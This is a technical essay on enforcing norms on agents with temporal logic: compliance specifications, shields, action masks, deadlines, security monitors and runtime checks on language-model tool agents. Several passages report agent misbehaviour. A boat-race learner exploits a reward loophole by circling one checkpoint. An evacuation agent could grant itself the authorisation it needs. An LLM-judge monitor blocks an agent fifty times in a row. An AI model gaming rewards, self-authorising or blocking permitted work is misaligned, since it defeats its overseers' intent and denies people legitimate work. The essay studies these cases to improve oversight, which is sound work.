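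The theorem therefore depends on the premise that permissions cannot be violated. Dinesh and colleagues make the same assumption independently. In their logic every run conforms to every permission, and a permission matters only as an exception to some obligation, a view they take from the legal theorist Alf Ross. A guard who stops a robot with a permit for the cycle lane violates a duty not to interfere, which is a separate obligation on a different agent, rather than the robot's permission. The theorem is about the traces of the agent that has the permission, and for those the premise is fair.

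It is less clear that a trace "complies" with a permission just because it cannot violate it. One could reasonably reserve "comply" for norms that can be broken, and then the proof would fail. The formula G(q → p) would satisfy premise 2 as originally stated. Its negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), means that the agent broke the rule at some point, which is not a permission.

The conclusion holds despite this objection, because one can also reach it without mentioning permissions. The robot that drives across on red had a duty to wait. A formula that means "waiting is obligatory when the light is red" should be true of its trace, and a formula that tracks compliance must be false of it, so no single formula can do both. This argument assumes only that an agent can violate a norm that is in force, and norms would be of little interest otherwise.

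Neither argument uses a temporal operator. The problem comes from negation. Exactly one of a formula and its negation is true of a given trace, but a trace can comply with both an obligation and the permission that negates it. Replacing LTL with a more expressive logic of traces would not help as long as negation works in the usual way. In their 2025 paper on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues say it is well known that LTL cannot model norms explicitly, and they use it to model norms implicitly.

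### The compliance specification

For a single obligation O(p|q), the implicit representation is short:

G(q → p)

The duty to wait at the kerb when the light is red becomes G((kerb ∧ red) → wait). Neufeld and colleagues call such a formula a compliance specification, because it is true of exactly the traces that comply with the norm. A compliance specification for a set of norms is true of exactly the traces on which the agent violates none of them. The formula G(q → p) looks much like Governatori's G, but it means only that p holds whenever q does. Since it does not mean "p is obligatory when q", nobody has to read its negation as a permission.

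That negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), is the norm's violation specification. Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in the 1950s proposed reading "p is obligatory" as "not-p necessarily implies a violation".

When p and q are Boolean combinations of labels, G(q → p) is always a safety formula. A set of norms, however, may have a compliance specification that LTL cannot express at all, because LTL cannot define every set of traces. A standard example is the rule that p must hold at every second step, whether or not it holds at the steps in between. An engineer can often make such a rule expressible by adding a label, in this case one that alternates between true and false.

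The compliance specification contains everything a shield needs to enforce one fixed rule, but it leaves out much of the norm, including permissions. For example, one city might expressly permit delivery robots in cycle lanes while another has no rule on the matter. A robot that uses the cycle lane violates nothing in either city, so the compliance specifications are the same. If both cities then ban vehicles from cycle lanes, the express permission may survive as an exception in the first city, but the second has no permission to preserve. An engineer who has kept only the formula cannot tell which city it came from. In their 2026 paper on deep reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues give such a permission its own "exception specification", a formula that is true when the agent uses the exemption. This works because they keep a separate formula for each norm, whereas a shield's guarantee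 requires joining the formulas into one.

The formula also omits the reason for the rule and who must do what. G(q → p) is equivalent to G(¬p → ¬q), so O(wait|red) has the same compliance specification as O(¬red|¬wait). The first norm requires a robot to wait when the light is red. The second requires the light not to be red whenever the robot is not waiting, which is a sensible instruction for whoever controls the light. If the robot could switch the light by radio, a shield for this formula would let it do that instead of waiting. Merging rules also obscures the reasons behind them. "Test every donation that is not source plasma" does not show that the plasma exemption came from a separate rule, so if the regulator repeals that rule, someone must go back to the text to find out what to change.

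Finally, a formula is either true or false of a trace, so it has no room for degrees of violation. Besides taking no account of repeated violations, it cannot treat an excused violation as a middle case, which is why Alechina and colleagues needed three formulas. Anyone who wants a single compliance specification for the Privacy Act has to decide on which side the weakly compliant runs belong. The strict choice is G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)), which is a safety formula. The lenient choice is

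G(¬order → (¬medical ∧ (personal → F destroy))),

which is not, because a company that has not yet destroyed the data can always still do so. Unless the designer sets a deadline for the destruction, a shield can guarantee the Act only on the strict reading, under which the agent never gets to use the defence in section 2.

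## Prohibitions and obligations with deadlines

Suppose an amendment to the fictional Privacy Act gave companies thirty days to destroy personal information that they had collected without a court order. With one step per day, the lenient compliance specification becomes

G(¬order → (¬medical ∧ (personal → F≤30 destroy))).

F≤k p means "p within k steps" and abbreviates p ∨ X p ∨ XX p ∨ …, where the last term has k nested X's. A company that still holds the data after day thirty has broken the Act, whatever it does later. The deadline makes the rule a safety property, so a shield can enforce it and still leave the agent its defence.

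The same test works for any norm. A shield can enforce a norm if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite initial part that already establishes the violation.

### Six kinds of norm

| Norm | Example | Compliance specification | Shortest bad prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of p | Never block a wheelchair ramp | G ¬p | one step, with p |
| Prohibition of p when q | No music after ten in the evening | G(q → ¬p) | one step, with q and p |
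| Order rule, "not b before a" | Do not enter before knocking | ¬b W a | one step, with b but not a |
| Maintenance of p from q until d | Keep the doors locked from departure until arrival | G(q → (d R p)) | one step, with q but not p |
| Achievement of p within k steps of q | Return a key within k steps of taking it | G(q → F≤k p) | k + 1 steps, with q on the first and p on none |
| Achievement of p after q and before d | Hand in a parcel before the depot closes | G(q → (p R ¬d)) | one step, with q and d |

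All six formulas belong to the syntactic safety fragment once they are in negation normal form, because F≤k is shorthand for nested X's.

In their 2025 paper on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues specify violations as F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) for maintenance and F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) for achievement before an event d. Negating these formulas and moving the negations inward gives the table's formulas for both.

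The rule in the last row is a safety property even though d may never happen. Any trace that violates it contains a step with q and a later step with d, with no p in between. If we cut the trace off right after d, no continuation can put p before that d, so the cut trace is a bad prefix. If d never happens, the rule is not violated, because p R ¬d is true of any trace on which ¬d always holds. For example, a robot whose depot never closes may keep the parcel indefinitely without breaking the rule.

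Some designers will want the robot to hand in the parcel even if the depot never closes. The formula G(q → (¬d U p)) requires this, but it adds a duty without a deadline, which a shield cannot enforce. A better remedy is to include the depot's opening hours in the abstraction. If the depot in the model always closes within eight hours, the shield has to ensure that the robot delivers the parcel before then.

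The formulas also determine what happens when a duty and its deadline fall on the same step, but the result is not always desirable. Under d R p, the doors must still be locked on the step of arrival, while p W d allows them to be unlocked then. Under p R ¬d, handing in the parcel on the step when the depot closes is too late. If the robot receives a parcel on that step, it violates the norm whatever it does. If the abstraction allows this at any time, no shield exists.

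The more lenient formula G(q → (¬d W p)) accepts a parcel handed in on the closing step, including one that arrived on that step. The choice between the formulas matters most when the depot may close without notice. The strict formula then requires the robot to hand in the parcel on the step when it receives it, because the depot may close on the next step. Under the lenient formula, a robot waiting at the counter can see the depot closing and still hand the parcel over on that step.

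Apart from the trigger q, this lenient formula is the same as the order rule, since "p by the time of d" means "no d before p". The two rules seem different because the robot controls the second event in only one of them. It decides when to enter a room, so the shield can withhold "enter" until the robot has knocked, however long that takes. But the depot closes at a time the robot doesn't control, so the shield has to make sure the robot gets there in time.

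### Returning a key in time

A robot in an office building may borrow a key if it returns the key within k steps:

G(take → F≤k return).

The robot moves one cell per step, and it can return the key only at its hook. Let D be the number of moves to the hook and r the number of steps left. r equals k on the step when the robot takes the key, and 0 on the last step when it can still return the key in time.

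While the robot has the key, the shield must keep D ≤ r. This is enough because the robot can then walk straight back, lowering D and r together, and reach the hook by the last permitted step. It is also necessary. Each step lowers r by one and D by at most one, so if D is greater than r, it stays greater, and the robot is still at least one move from the hook when r reaches 0. The elimination procedure for safety games finds the same boundary. Its first round removes the positions with r = 0 and D ≥ 1, its second those with r = 1 and D ≥ 2, and so on.

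The difference r − D is the number of spare steps. Moving towards the hook uses none, waiting uses one, and moving away uses two, because the robot also has to come back. The shield therefore allows waiting when at least one step is spare and moving away when at least two are.

Suppose k = 10, and the robot takes the key at the hook and walks away. After four moves, D = 4 and r = 5. The robot has one spare step, which it can use to unlock something, and then it must go straight back. It returns the key on the tenth step. Until then, an observer of the trace would see no sign that the robot was close to breaking the rule, even though the shield has been restricting it since the fourth move.

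Now add a door on the only route to the hook. When the robot tries to pass, the door may stay shut for one step, but it always opens on the next try. On the far side of the door, the condition becomes

D + 1 ≤ r.

If D were equal to r and the door stayed shut, r would fall by one while D stayed the same, and the robot would be late. With one step in reserve, the robot still has D ≤ r after the delay. The old condition, D ≤ r, is enough when the robot is on the hook's side of the door or when the door has just delayed it, so the shield has to record the delay. To go out through the door, the robot needs three spare steps: one to go out, one to come back, and one in case the door sticks.

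Suppose the door is between the second and third cells from the hook, and k is still 10. The robot can still get four cells away if it gets through the door without delay, but it can no longer spend a step there, so the third cell is the only one beyond the door where it can use the key. If the door in the abstraction could stay shut indefinitely, no reserve of steps would be large enough, and the shield would never let the robot carry the key through, no matter how rarely the real door stuck.

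### When no strategy can meet the deadline

If a robot cannot be sure of meeting a deadline, the shield's response depends on who triggers the duty. Suppose k is 10 and the robot finds the key on a desk twelve moves from the hook. Taking the key would make a violation certain, so the shield blocks "take". In effect, the duty to return keys also prohibits taking keys that are too far from the hook to return in time. This is reasonable, like the norm against making promises one cannot keep.

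If staff can instead put a key into the robot's tray at any moment, the shield has to keep the robot within k moves of the hook all day, even if nobody gives it a key. A duty to reach any injured person within five minutes would likewise confine a robot to places from which it could reach everyone in that time. The rule sets no explicit limit on where the robot can be when nobody is hurt, but guaranteeing the deadline in the worst case requires one. If the robot starts too far away, no shield exists until the designer relaxes the deadline.

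A deadline can also expose a conflict between rules. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) describes an office door that must be locked at night, unlocked by day, and opened eventually if there is a fire. A program can compute a controller that satisfies all these rules, but if a fire breaks out at night, the controller waits until morning to open the door. If the deadline for opening the door is shorter than the night, no controller can satisfy all the rules, and the designer learns that the locking rule needs an exception for fires.

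### The cost of counting

A deadline adds memory to the safety automaton. For the key rule, the automaton needs one state for "no key out", one for each of the k possible numbers of steps left after the key is taken, and an error state, or k + 2 states in total. A thirty-minute limit with one step per second therefore takes 1,802 states. This is modest, but Heim and Dimitrova point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the rule if the limit is written as a number, because each extra digit multiplies the states by about ten.

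Overlapping duties can require an automaton with many more states, depending on how the agent discharges them. If one act discharges every open duty, as when one visit to the post room delivers all the letters, the automaton only has to track the oldest duty, whose deadline comes first. If the duty is to keep something true for k steps after each trigger, the automaton only has to track the latest trigger. But if three keys must each be returned to a separate hook, the automaton needs a countdown for each key. With k = 10, each countdown has 11 possible values, so there are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 safe states.

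Obligations to act at an exact time are the worst case. For the rule "call back exactly k minutes after each missed call", the automaton has to record which of the last k minutes had a missed call, which takes 2ᵏ safe states, or more than a billion for k = 30. If the rule is relaxed to "call back within k minutes" and one callback can answer all earlier missed calls, the automaton needs only 31 safe states for k = 30.

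Heim and Dimitrova's *countdown-timer games* replace the chain of states that counts the steps in "*a* within 50 steps" with one state and a timer. If the timer runs out before *a* happens, the play moves to an unsafe state. Overlapping obligations get several timers of the same length. The game is equivalent to the fully expanded one, but their prototype can often solve it without expanding it. On specifications with large limits, the prototype outperformed the leading tools for computing controllers from temporal logic.

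### Writing the conditions by hand

A shield computes which actions are safe using a rule about whole traces. In Varricchione and colleagues' pure-past action masking, the designer instead writes a formula φₐ about the trace so far for each action a, and the agent may take a exactly when φₐ is true.

These formulas use two operators about the past. "Yesterday p" means that p held at the previous step. "p since q" means that q held at some step up to now and that p has held at every step after it. "Once p" means that p has held at some point, and is short for "true since p". The order rule "do not enter before knocking" needs only one condition, φ_enter = once knock. A program can evaluate these formulas at each step without storing the history, because their truth depends only on the current labels and on which parts of the formulas were true one step ago.

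Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every shield there is a mask that allows exactly the same actions, provided the mask can read the labels, the agent's actions and the current state of the shield's abstraction. The shield's decision depends on these and on the state of its safety automaton. For automata built from LTL formulas, an older theorem gives each state a past formula that is true of exactly the histories that lead there. The formula φₐ can therefore list all the situations in which the shield allows action a.

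This proof starts from a finished shield, for which a program has already solved the game. Designers who write a mask from scratch must do the looking ahead themselves. For example, a literal translation of the key rule with k = 10 would forbid everything except "return" once ten steps have passed since "take". Under that mask, the robot can wander off for nine steps, and on the tenth its only permitted action is one it cannot perform from where it is. A correct mask must contain the inequality D ≤ r, which the designer has to derive first. Varricchione and colleagues assume that a mask always leaves the agent at least one action, although their own mask for the water tank, read literally, does not.

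Varricchione and colleagues report that a mask enlarges the learner's state space by a single exponential in the length of its formulas, compared with a double exponential for shields. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of masks, because the designer of the mask has already done part of the work that the shield's computation includes, and the theorem puts no limit on how long the formulas for a given shield may be. They recommend masks where a rule translates easily into conditions on actions, or where nobody has an abstraction of the environment.

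Masks were tested on two small tasks, each on a 5 × 5 grid. In the first, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests at a party. It must not serve alcohol to children, or serve anyone a second drink or a second snack. The mask was a single condition on the "serve" action. The masked robot was compared with one that had a restraining bolt, which gives extra reward for satisfying a rule but doesn't block any actions. Over ten runs, the masked robot learned to complete all the deliveries sooner and earned more reward. The mask made violations impossible, whereas the robot with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times.

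The second task was a boat race with a loophole in its reward. The boat earned points for reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction, and an ordinary learner discovered that it could go back and forth over the same checkpoint. Its median score for actual progress was 0. The mask allowed a move west only if the last checkpoint was the southern or eastern one, with similar conditions for the other directions, and the masked boat learned to complete laps. The four conditions amount to directions for sailing round the track, which weakens this result as evidence. Neither task tests deadlines, where a hand-written mask is most likely to go wrong.

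### Rules with numbers in them

Many norms compare quantities. "Drive no faster than the posted limit" involves two numbers, while LTL has only labels that are true or false. A designer can add a label for each possible speed and limit, but this gets unwieldy and fails if there are infinitely many values.

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, allow comparisons such as speed ≤ limit in place of labels. Their method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false label, then adds a formula that records which combinations of labels the agent can bring about, given the numbers the environment has chosen. A standard program solves the resulting game, and at run time an arithmetic solver turns the chosen combination back into numbers.

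In the main example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the agent answers with an integer y. If x is below 10, the agent's answer at the next step must be greater than 9. If x is at least 10, its answer at the current step must not exceed x. Suppose the environment picks 5 and then 10, and the agent answers the 10 with 11. That answer must be greater than 9 because of the earlier 5 and at most 10 because of the current 10, so the shield changes it to 10, the only integer that satisfies both rules.

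When several corrections are possible, the shield can choose the one closest to what the agent proposed, so a car that is slightly too fast slows down slightly. Rodríguez and colleagues build one version of the shield from the full winning region and another from a single winning strategy. The second is faster to compute but corrects some actions that were already safe. On 13 specifications from earlier work, their shields averaged 0.16 milliseconds per output, compared with 0.56 for the earlier method.

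These shields look ahead, but they can use only what the logic can express. Each comparison involves numbers from a single step, so the logic cannot express that a robot's distance from the hook changes by at most one per step. A program therefore could not use that limit to derive D ≤ r. For such rules, the designer still needs an abstraction that describes how the numbers change.

### Rules for language-model agents

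In 2026, several groups applied temporal rules to agents built on large language models. These agents act by calling tools, for example to book a flight or issue a refund. Companies have manuals for such tasks, and many of the rules in them specify the order of steps. Each tool call is a natural point to check these rules. Some of the groups' systems look ahead, as a shield does, while others check only the next call.

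Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, look ahead. Language models translate the manual into LTL, and a program then solves a game between the agent and its environment. The solution marks each tool as unsafe if calling it would break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable. One rule in their travel example requires the agent to check the distance before any booking:

¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance.

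The agent must also make a booking before it ends the session with the call "done". This is an achievement obligation whose deadline the agent controls, so the system can refuse "done" until the booking exists. The system does not refuse indefinitely, and in one set of tests it stopped refusing after 25 calls.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and measured the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. Across four domains and two commercial models, their system raised this share by 3 to 27 percentage points. It rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks, and from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1, a small open model, on a set of banking tasks.

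Much of the gain seems to come from the system suggesting a lawful call whenever it blocks one. A guarantee that a lawful action exists does not help much if the agent cannot find it. A rule-based system that only blocked calls stopped an unjustified business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but 5 runs then ended without any flight. Another system, in which a language model judged each call, blocked the same agent 50 times in a row.

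*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that vets only the next call. It turns each rule, such as "no refund before a policy check" or "at most two transfers", into an automaton and blocks a call that would permanently violate the rule. Xiao and colleagues also prove a version of the finite-witness test for sessions that end. If a rule is a safety property and the environment behaves as assumed, a finished session violates the rule exactly when some initial part of the session already violated it permanently.

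ContrAgent was tested on customer-service tasks from seven domains, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. Without supervision, the agent completed 91% of the allowed tasks but avoided only 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% and avoided 98%. With the rules in the prompt instead, it completed 64% and avoided 94%, and with a second language model judging each call, it completed 24% and avoided 98%. With a weaker agent, putting the rules in the prompt prevented only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still prevented 98%.

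For rules like these, checking only the next call is enough. The agent can always run the policy check first, and it can always decline to make a third transfer, so blocking one call never traps it. This kind of check can fail when rules create duties. Suppose one rule requires the agent's next call after a refund to notify the customer, and another requires that same call to notify the bank. ContrAgent checks each rule separately, so it would allow the refund and then reject every possible next call. Separate shields for the water tank's level and valve have the same weakness. ContrAgent's check for conflicts between rules would not catch the conflict between these two notification rules, because an agent that never issues a refund satisfies both. A program that solved one game for both rules would block the refund.

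*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also checks one call at a time, and it scores duties of the form "eventually" after the run. In its mildest setting, the system blocks a violating call and gives a warning, but allows the call if the agent repeats it. This improved compliance for five of seven models, with the largest gains for the weakest, while two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave the worst results for four of the seven because the agents had no chance to recover. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that instead checks the agent's whole plan against temporal rules before the agent carries out any of it, so it looks ahead as far as the plan goes.

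*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about the past for an agent that organises medical evacuations. The system looks one step ahead by trying each call on a copy of its model of the world, then carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. The designers wrote one rule to prevent a violation further ahead, by forbidding the agent to open a data channel through which a patient's record could later leave the permitted network.

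A simple planner with no information about the rules broke them in 77% of 400 simulated missions. With the system in place, the planner never broke the rules, but it delivered the patient's record in 85% of missions, down from 100%. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the difference to missions in which the planner could not reach any lawful destination.

One rule about the order of actions also had a loophole. The agent was allowed to release a record only after someone had authorised it, but one of its tools let it grant the authorisation itself. Counting only authorisations from others closed the loophole. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that such rules depend on a recorded history, which an attacker may be able to write to.

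One example is an instruction to evacuate urgent casualties within the hour. Its formal version allows an aircraft to take off for an urgent casualty only if the casualty report arrived during the past hour. This rule prohibits late flights but doesn't require any flight, so an agent that never sends an aircraft complies with it. Sixty-one minutes after the report, the system would block the rescue.

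The intended rule, G(report → F≤60 launch) with one step per minute, is a safety property, but a filter on tool calls could not enforce it by blocking alone. A robot in a safety game takes an action at every step, so a shield can force the required action by blocking all the others. A language-model agent can let the hour pass without calling any tool, and then the filter has nothing to block.

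## Duties without a deadline

Without its time limit, the evacuation rule is G(report → F launch), which requires a flight at some time after every report of an urgent casualty. A delay of an hour, or even a year, no longer breaks the rule. Many ordinary duties also have no deadline. A loan between friends often has no due date, but the borrower must repay it at some time (F repay). A help desk must answer every request at some time (G(request → F answer)). A security robot must visit the vault infinitely often (G F vault), so at every step there is still a visit to come.

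Like F door, these have no bad prefix, because every finite beginning has a lawful continuation. The debtor can repay at the next step. The help desk can give an answer that settles every open request, and it may then receive no more. The robot can go to the vault and stay there forever.

A safety game for a duty without a deadline has no unsafe state, so the shield allows every action at every step, even if, for example, a debtor never pays.

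### Splitting a mixed norm

Many norms combine a duty without a deadline with something a shield can enforce. Alpern and Schneider's theorem states that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this, let P be the set of allowed traces, and let its safety half, S, be the set of traces with no bad prefix for P. Let the liveness half, L, contain every trace in P and every trace outside S. A trace in both S and L must be in P, because the other traces in L are outside S. Conversely, every trace in P is in both S and L.

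The remaining step is to show that L is a liveness property, which means that every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, it is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

The lenient reading of the fictional Privacy Act, G(¬order → (¬medical ∧ (personal → F destroy))), splits like this:

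- G(¬order → ¬medical), a safety property;
- G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy), a liveness property.

A shield that enforces only the safety half stops the company's software from collecting medical information without a court order. But it lets the software collect personal information illegally and keep it forever, which the Act does not excuse.

With a model of the environment, a shield can also block actions that would make a duty impossible to fulfil. If the software can erase the files only while the company still owns the disk, for example, a shield could block the sale of the disk. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) build shields of this kind in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. Their specifications belong to GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which both the assumptions about the environment and the duties of the agent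 may include formulas of the form G F p. A program solves the game for the whole specification, and the shield blocks the actions that leave the winning region. Georgescu and colleagues state that the duty remains achievable from every state the agent visits, but that the shield does not enforce it. The company may therefore keep both the disk and the files for ever.

Duties without deadlines can also conflict with each other. "Leave the gate open for good at some point" is F G open, and "close it for good at some point" is F G ¬open. After any finite beginning, the agent can still satisfy either one, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has at least two states. A designer who checks such duties one at a time can therefore miss that no agent can comply with all of them.

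### Monitors that halt and monitors that hold back

Computer security researchers found the same limit long before shields were used on learning agents. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and operating system security kernels work this way. Because such a monitor has no information about the program's future steps, and the program may stop at any moment, it cannot allow an unacceptable beginning that a later step might repair. If it rejects a run, it must also do so after finitely many steps. These monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties.

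In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing. The rule "service follows payment" has no bad prefix, because the seller could still provide the service later.

There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. "Nobody waits more than a minute for the printer" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor terminates a program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a terminated program takes no more steps. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues account for this difference by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

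Termination is a poor way to enforce most duties. If a monitor switches a robot off the day before its debt is due, the debt stays unpaid. A shield can steer the robot to pay on time, but without a deadline it has no last moment from which to work backwards.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) asked what a monitor gains if it can also suppress and insert actions. The main new technique is delay, in which the monitor reports each action to the program as done but holds it back until the held actions form a lawful sequence.

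The policy that any run which does anything must eventually perform an audit is a liveness property. The monitor holds back every action until the program performs the audit, then releases the whole sequence. If the audit never comes, no action takes effect in the outside world, and an empty run complies with the policy.

The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. Such a property allows an infinite run exactly when it would allow infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings as complete runs. These properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

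The rule "return every key at some time" does not qualify if there are two keys. Suppose a robot takes key A, takes key B, returns A, takes A again, returns B, takes B again, and so on. It returns every key it takes, but at least one key is always out after the first step. The monitor could therefore never release the actions it holds, even though the run obeys the rule. The rule does qualify if there is only one key, because each return then completes a transaction.

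Although the monitor can insert actions, it cannot perform the missing audit itself, because Ligatti and colleagues also require it to leave lawful runs unchanged. A run without an audit so far may still turn out to be lawful, and inserting the audit would alter it.

Delaying actions works better for database transactions than for robots. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot hold back an email if the program needs the reply, and a robot cannot cross a road provisionally. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) likewise distinguishes shields from these editing monitors, because a shield must react immediately and interfere only when necessary.

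### Why no shield allows every lawful delay

A shield could still force a robot to act at some point by blocking every other action, but deciding when is difficult. Suppose a robot is in a meeting room and has two actions, *stay* and *leave*. Once it has left, it does not come back. Its duty is F leave, so it may leave at the first step or the millionth, and it violates the duty only by staying for ever.

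Unlike a safety property, this duty has no most permissive shield. Let σₙ be the strategy that lets the robot stay up to n times and then makes it leave. Every σₙ fulfils the duty. Suppose M is a most permissive winning strategy. When the robot has stayed n times, σₙ₊₁ still allows it to stay once more, so M must too. This holds for every n, so M allows *stay* at every step. The robot can then stay for ever, so M is not a winning strategy.

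The argument fails for safety properties because a run satisfies such a property whenever all its finite beginnings are harmless. In the meeting room, staying forever is a violation even though every finite beginning of that stay is harmless.

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves the general result that any game with a most permissive winning strategy is in essence a safety game, which the agent wins just by staying in the winning region. In any other game, some losing path stays entirely inside the winning region. For each finite beginning of that path, there is a winning strategy that follows it and then leaves the path. A most permissive strategy would have to include all of these strategies, so it would also allow the whole losing path and could not be winning.

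As a substitute, Bernet and colleagues add counters that limit how often play may pass through undesirable states before it reaches a better one. States where a counter overflows are treated as unsafe, so the result is a safety game. Its most permissive strategy allows everything that memoryless winning strategies allow in the original game. In the meeting room example, the only memoryless winning strategy is to leave at once, so this guarantees very little, and the smallest sufficient counter allows no delay. A larger counter allows a longer delay, but no counter allows every lawful delay.

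### Adding a deadline

The usual fix is to choose a number k and replace F leave with F≤k leave. A shield can enforce this, but it rules out runs in which the robot first leaves after step k, which the original duty allows. Schneider notes that, in general, enforcing a stronger policy also enforces the weaker policy but may rule out runs that never violated it.

A generous k causes few problems when the robot alone decides when to act, but more when the environment controls the timing. For example, the delivery robot at the kerb must never be on the road while the light is red. If every green phase is long enough to cross and a red light turns green with probability 0.3 at each step, the robot will almost certainly get across, but the light stays red for 20 steps with probability 0.7²⁰, or about once in 1,250 waits. In the safety game, which has no probabilities, the light may stay red for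 any number of steps, so no shield can guarantee delivery by any deadline.

A designer could assume that the light turns green again and again (G F green), which GR(1) can express. The robot can then guarantee F door by waiting for green and crossing. It still cannot guarantee the version with a deadline, F≤k door, for any k, because the assumption doesn't limit how long a single red phase lasts.

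Who may choose the deadline k depends on what the norm leaves open. If a lender doesn't mind when the money comes back, every k complies with the duty, and the robot's owner can pick one for convenience. Missing that deadline would be an engineering fault but not yet a breach of the duty. But most lenders do mind. A duty to answer "within a reasonable time" also has a limit, even though nobody has written it down as a number. If k exceeds that limit, the shield will let the robot violate the norm. Choosing k then means interpreting the norm, which is a job for a legislator, a court or the person to whom the robot owes the duty. The engineer should at least ask one of them.

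The same question arises for Georgescu and colleagues' system, which rewrites its specification while the agent is running. When the environment breaks an assumption, a program first weakens the assumptions. If no controller can satisfy the resulting specification, the program also weakens the agent's duties. This is a sensible way to keep a mine pump running, but if the duty were a legal one, the program would be amending the law, even if it reported the change clearly.

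### Steering with strategy templates

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that enforce duties without a stated deadline. These Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs) act on a trained agent whose policy gives a probability to each action. A program first solves a game for the whole specification, including its liveness part, and extracts a strategy template, which contains three kinds of condition on the agent's actions.

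| Condition | What it requires | Example of a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | The agent never takes it | Never cross on red |
| Co-live action | The agent takes it only finitely often | At some point, stop using the staff entrance for good |
| Live-group | If the agent is infinitely often in a state where the group offers an action, it takes an action from the group infinitely often | Keep visiting the vault |

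For the meeting room, the template is a single live-group containing *leave*. A robot that stays forever is in the room infinitely often and never takes that action, so it breaks the condition. Every other run satisfies it, so the template allows every lawful delay without setting a deadline. This doesn't contradict the proof above, because a template describes a set of strategies rather than a single one. It doesn't specify when the robot should leave, so a shield that enforces it needs a way to determine this.

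STARs do so by shifting probabilities. In each state, the shield takes the policy's probability for each action and changes it as follows:

- for an unsafe action, it sets the probability to 0;
- for a co-live action, it subtracts γ times the number of times the agent has already taken it;
- for an action in a live-group, it adds γ times the number of opportunities the agent has missed since it last took an action from the group.

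The shield rescales the results to add up to 1, drops every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. The enforcement parameter γ sets how quickly the pressure grows, and an operator can change it during a run, for instance when a robot's battery is low and the robot has to visit the charger soon.

Suppose the policy in the meeting room gives *stay* a probability of 0.95 and *leave* 0.05. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.01, the probability of staying after c earlier stays is

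0.95 / (1 + 0.1c).

The shield reduces the average number of times the robot stays before it leaves from 19 to fewer than 4. After 940 stays, the probability of staying again has fallen to the threshold, so the shield drops *stay* and the robot must leave.

Anand and colleagues prove in an appendix that, for templates made up only of live-groups, the number of missed opportunities never exceeds the larger of 1 and (1/θ − 1)/γ, which is 990 for the values above. This limit is a deadline, and whoever sets γ and θ has chosen it, perhaps without noticing. The question of who may choose the deadline therefore applies to these parameters as much as to k.

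A limit on missed opportunities is better than a limit on steps. The delivery robot cannot lawfully cross while the light is red, so only the green phases it lets pass count against the limit. A STAR can therefore make the robot deliver its parcel with probability 1 in the case where no step deadline was enforceable.

The designer can also make the limit as loose as they like. Anand and colleagues prove that for any length of run and any margin ε, some γ and θ lower the probability of each history of that length by less than ε, provided the history can still be continued lawfully. These parameters depend on the length, which is necessary if no single shield can allow every delay. Under further conditions, the designer can also make the loss of reward as small as they want.

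Anand and colleagues describe an easy way for an agent that maximises discounted reward to get both high reward and compliance, which is to keep γ very low at first and raise it late in the run. Early rewards count most, so the agent collects those first and fulfils the duty later. A debtor that did this would eventually repay, so F repay would be true of its trace, but the lender might reasonably feel that the formula leaves out part of the duty.

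The main experiments used 383 random grid worlds, between 5 and 13 cells wide. In each, a robot had learned to collect reward, and the shield added a duty to keep visiting a goal region. The rewarding cells were far from the goal in 189 grids and close to it in 194. Anand and colleagues ran each robot for 100,000 steps and compared STARs with a simple alternative that made the policy more random. At a similar average reward, the robots with STARs visited the goal much more often. Raising γ led to more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the goal was far from the rewarding cells.

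These results show less about enforcing G F goal than they seem to. Anand and colleagues point out that if the robot can reach every cell from every other, a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability already satisfies this formula with probability 1, without any shield. The shield improved how often the robot visited the goal, but the formula does not specify a frequency, so an owner who cares about frequency needs a quantitative norm. The simple alternative was also a weak baseline, chosen because the tools for the most similar earlier shields were not accessible.

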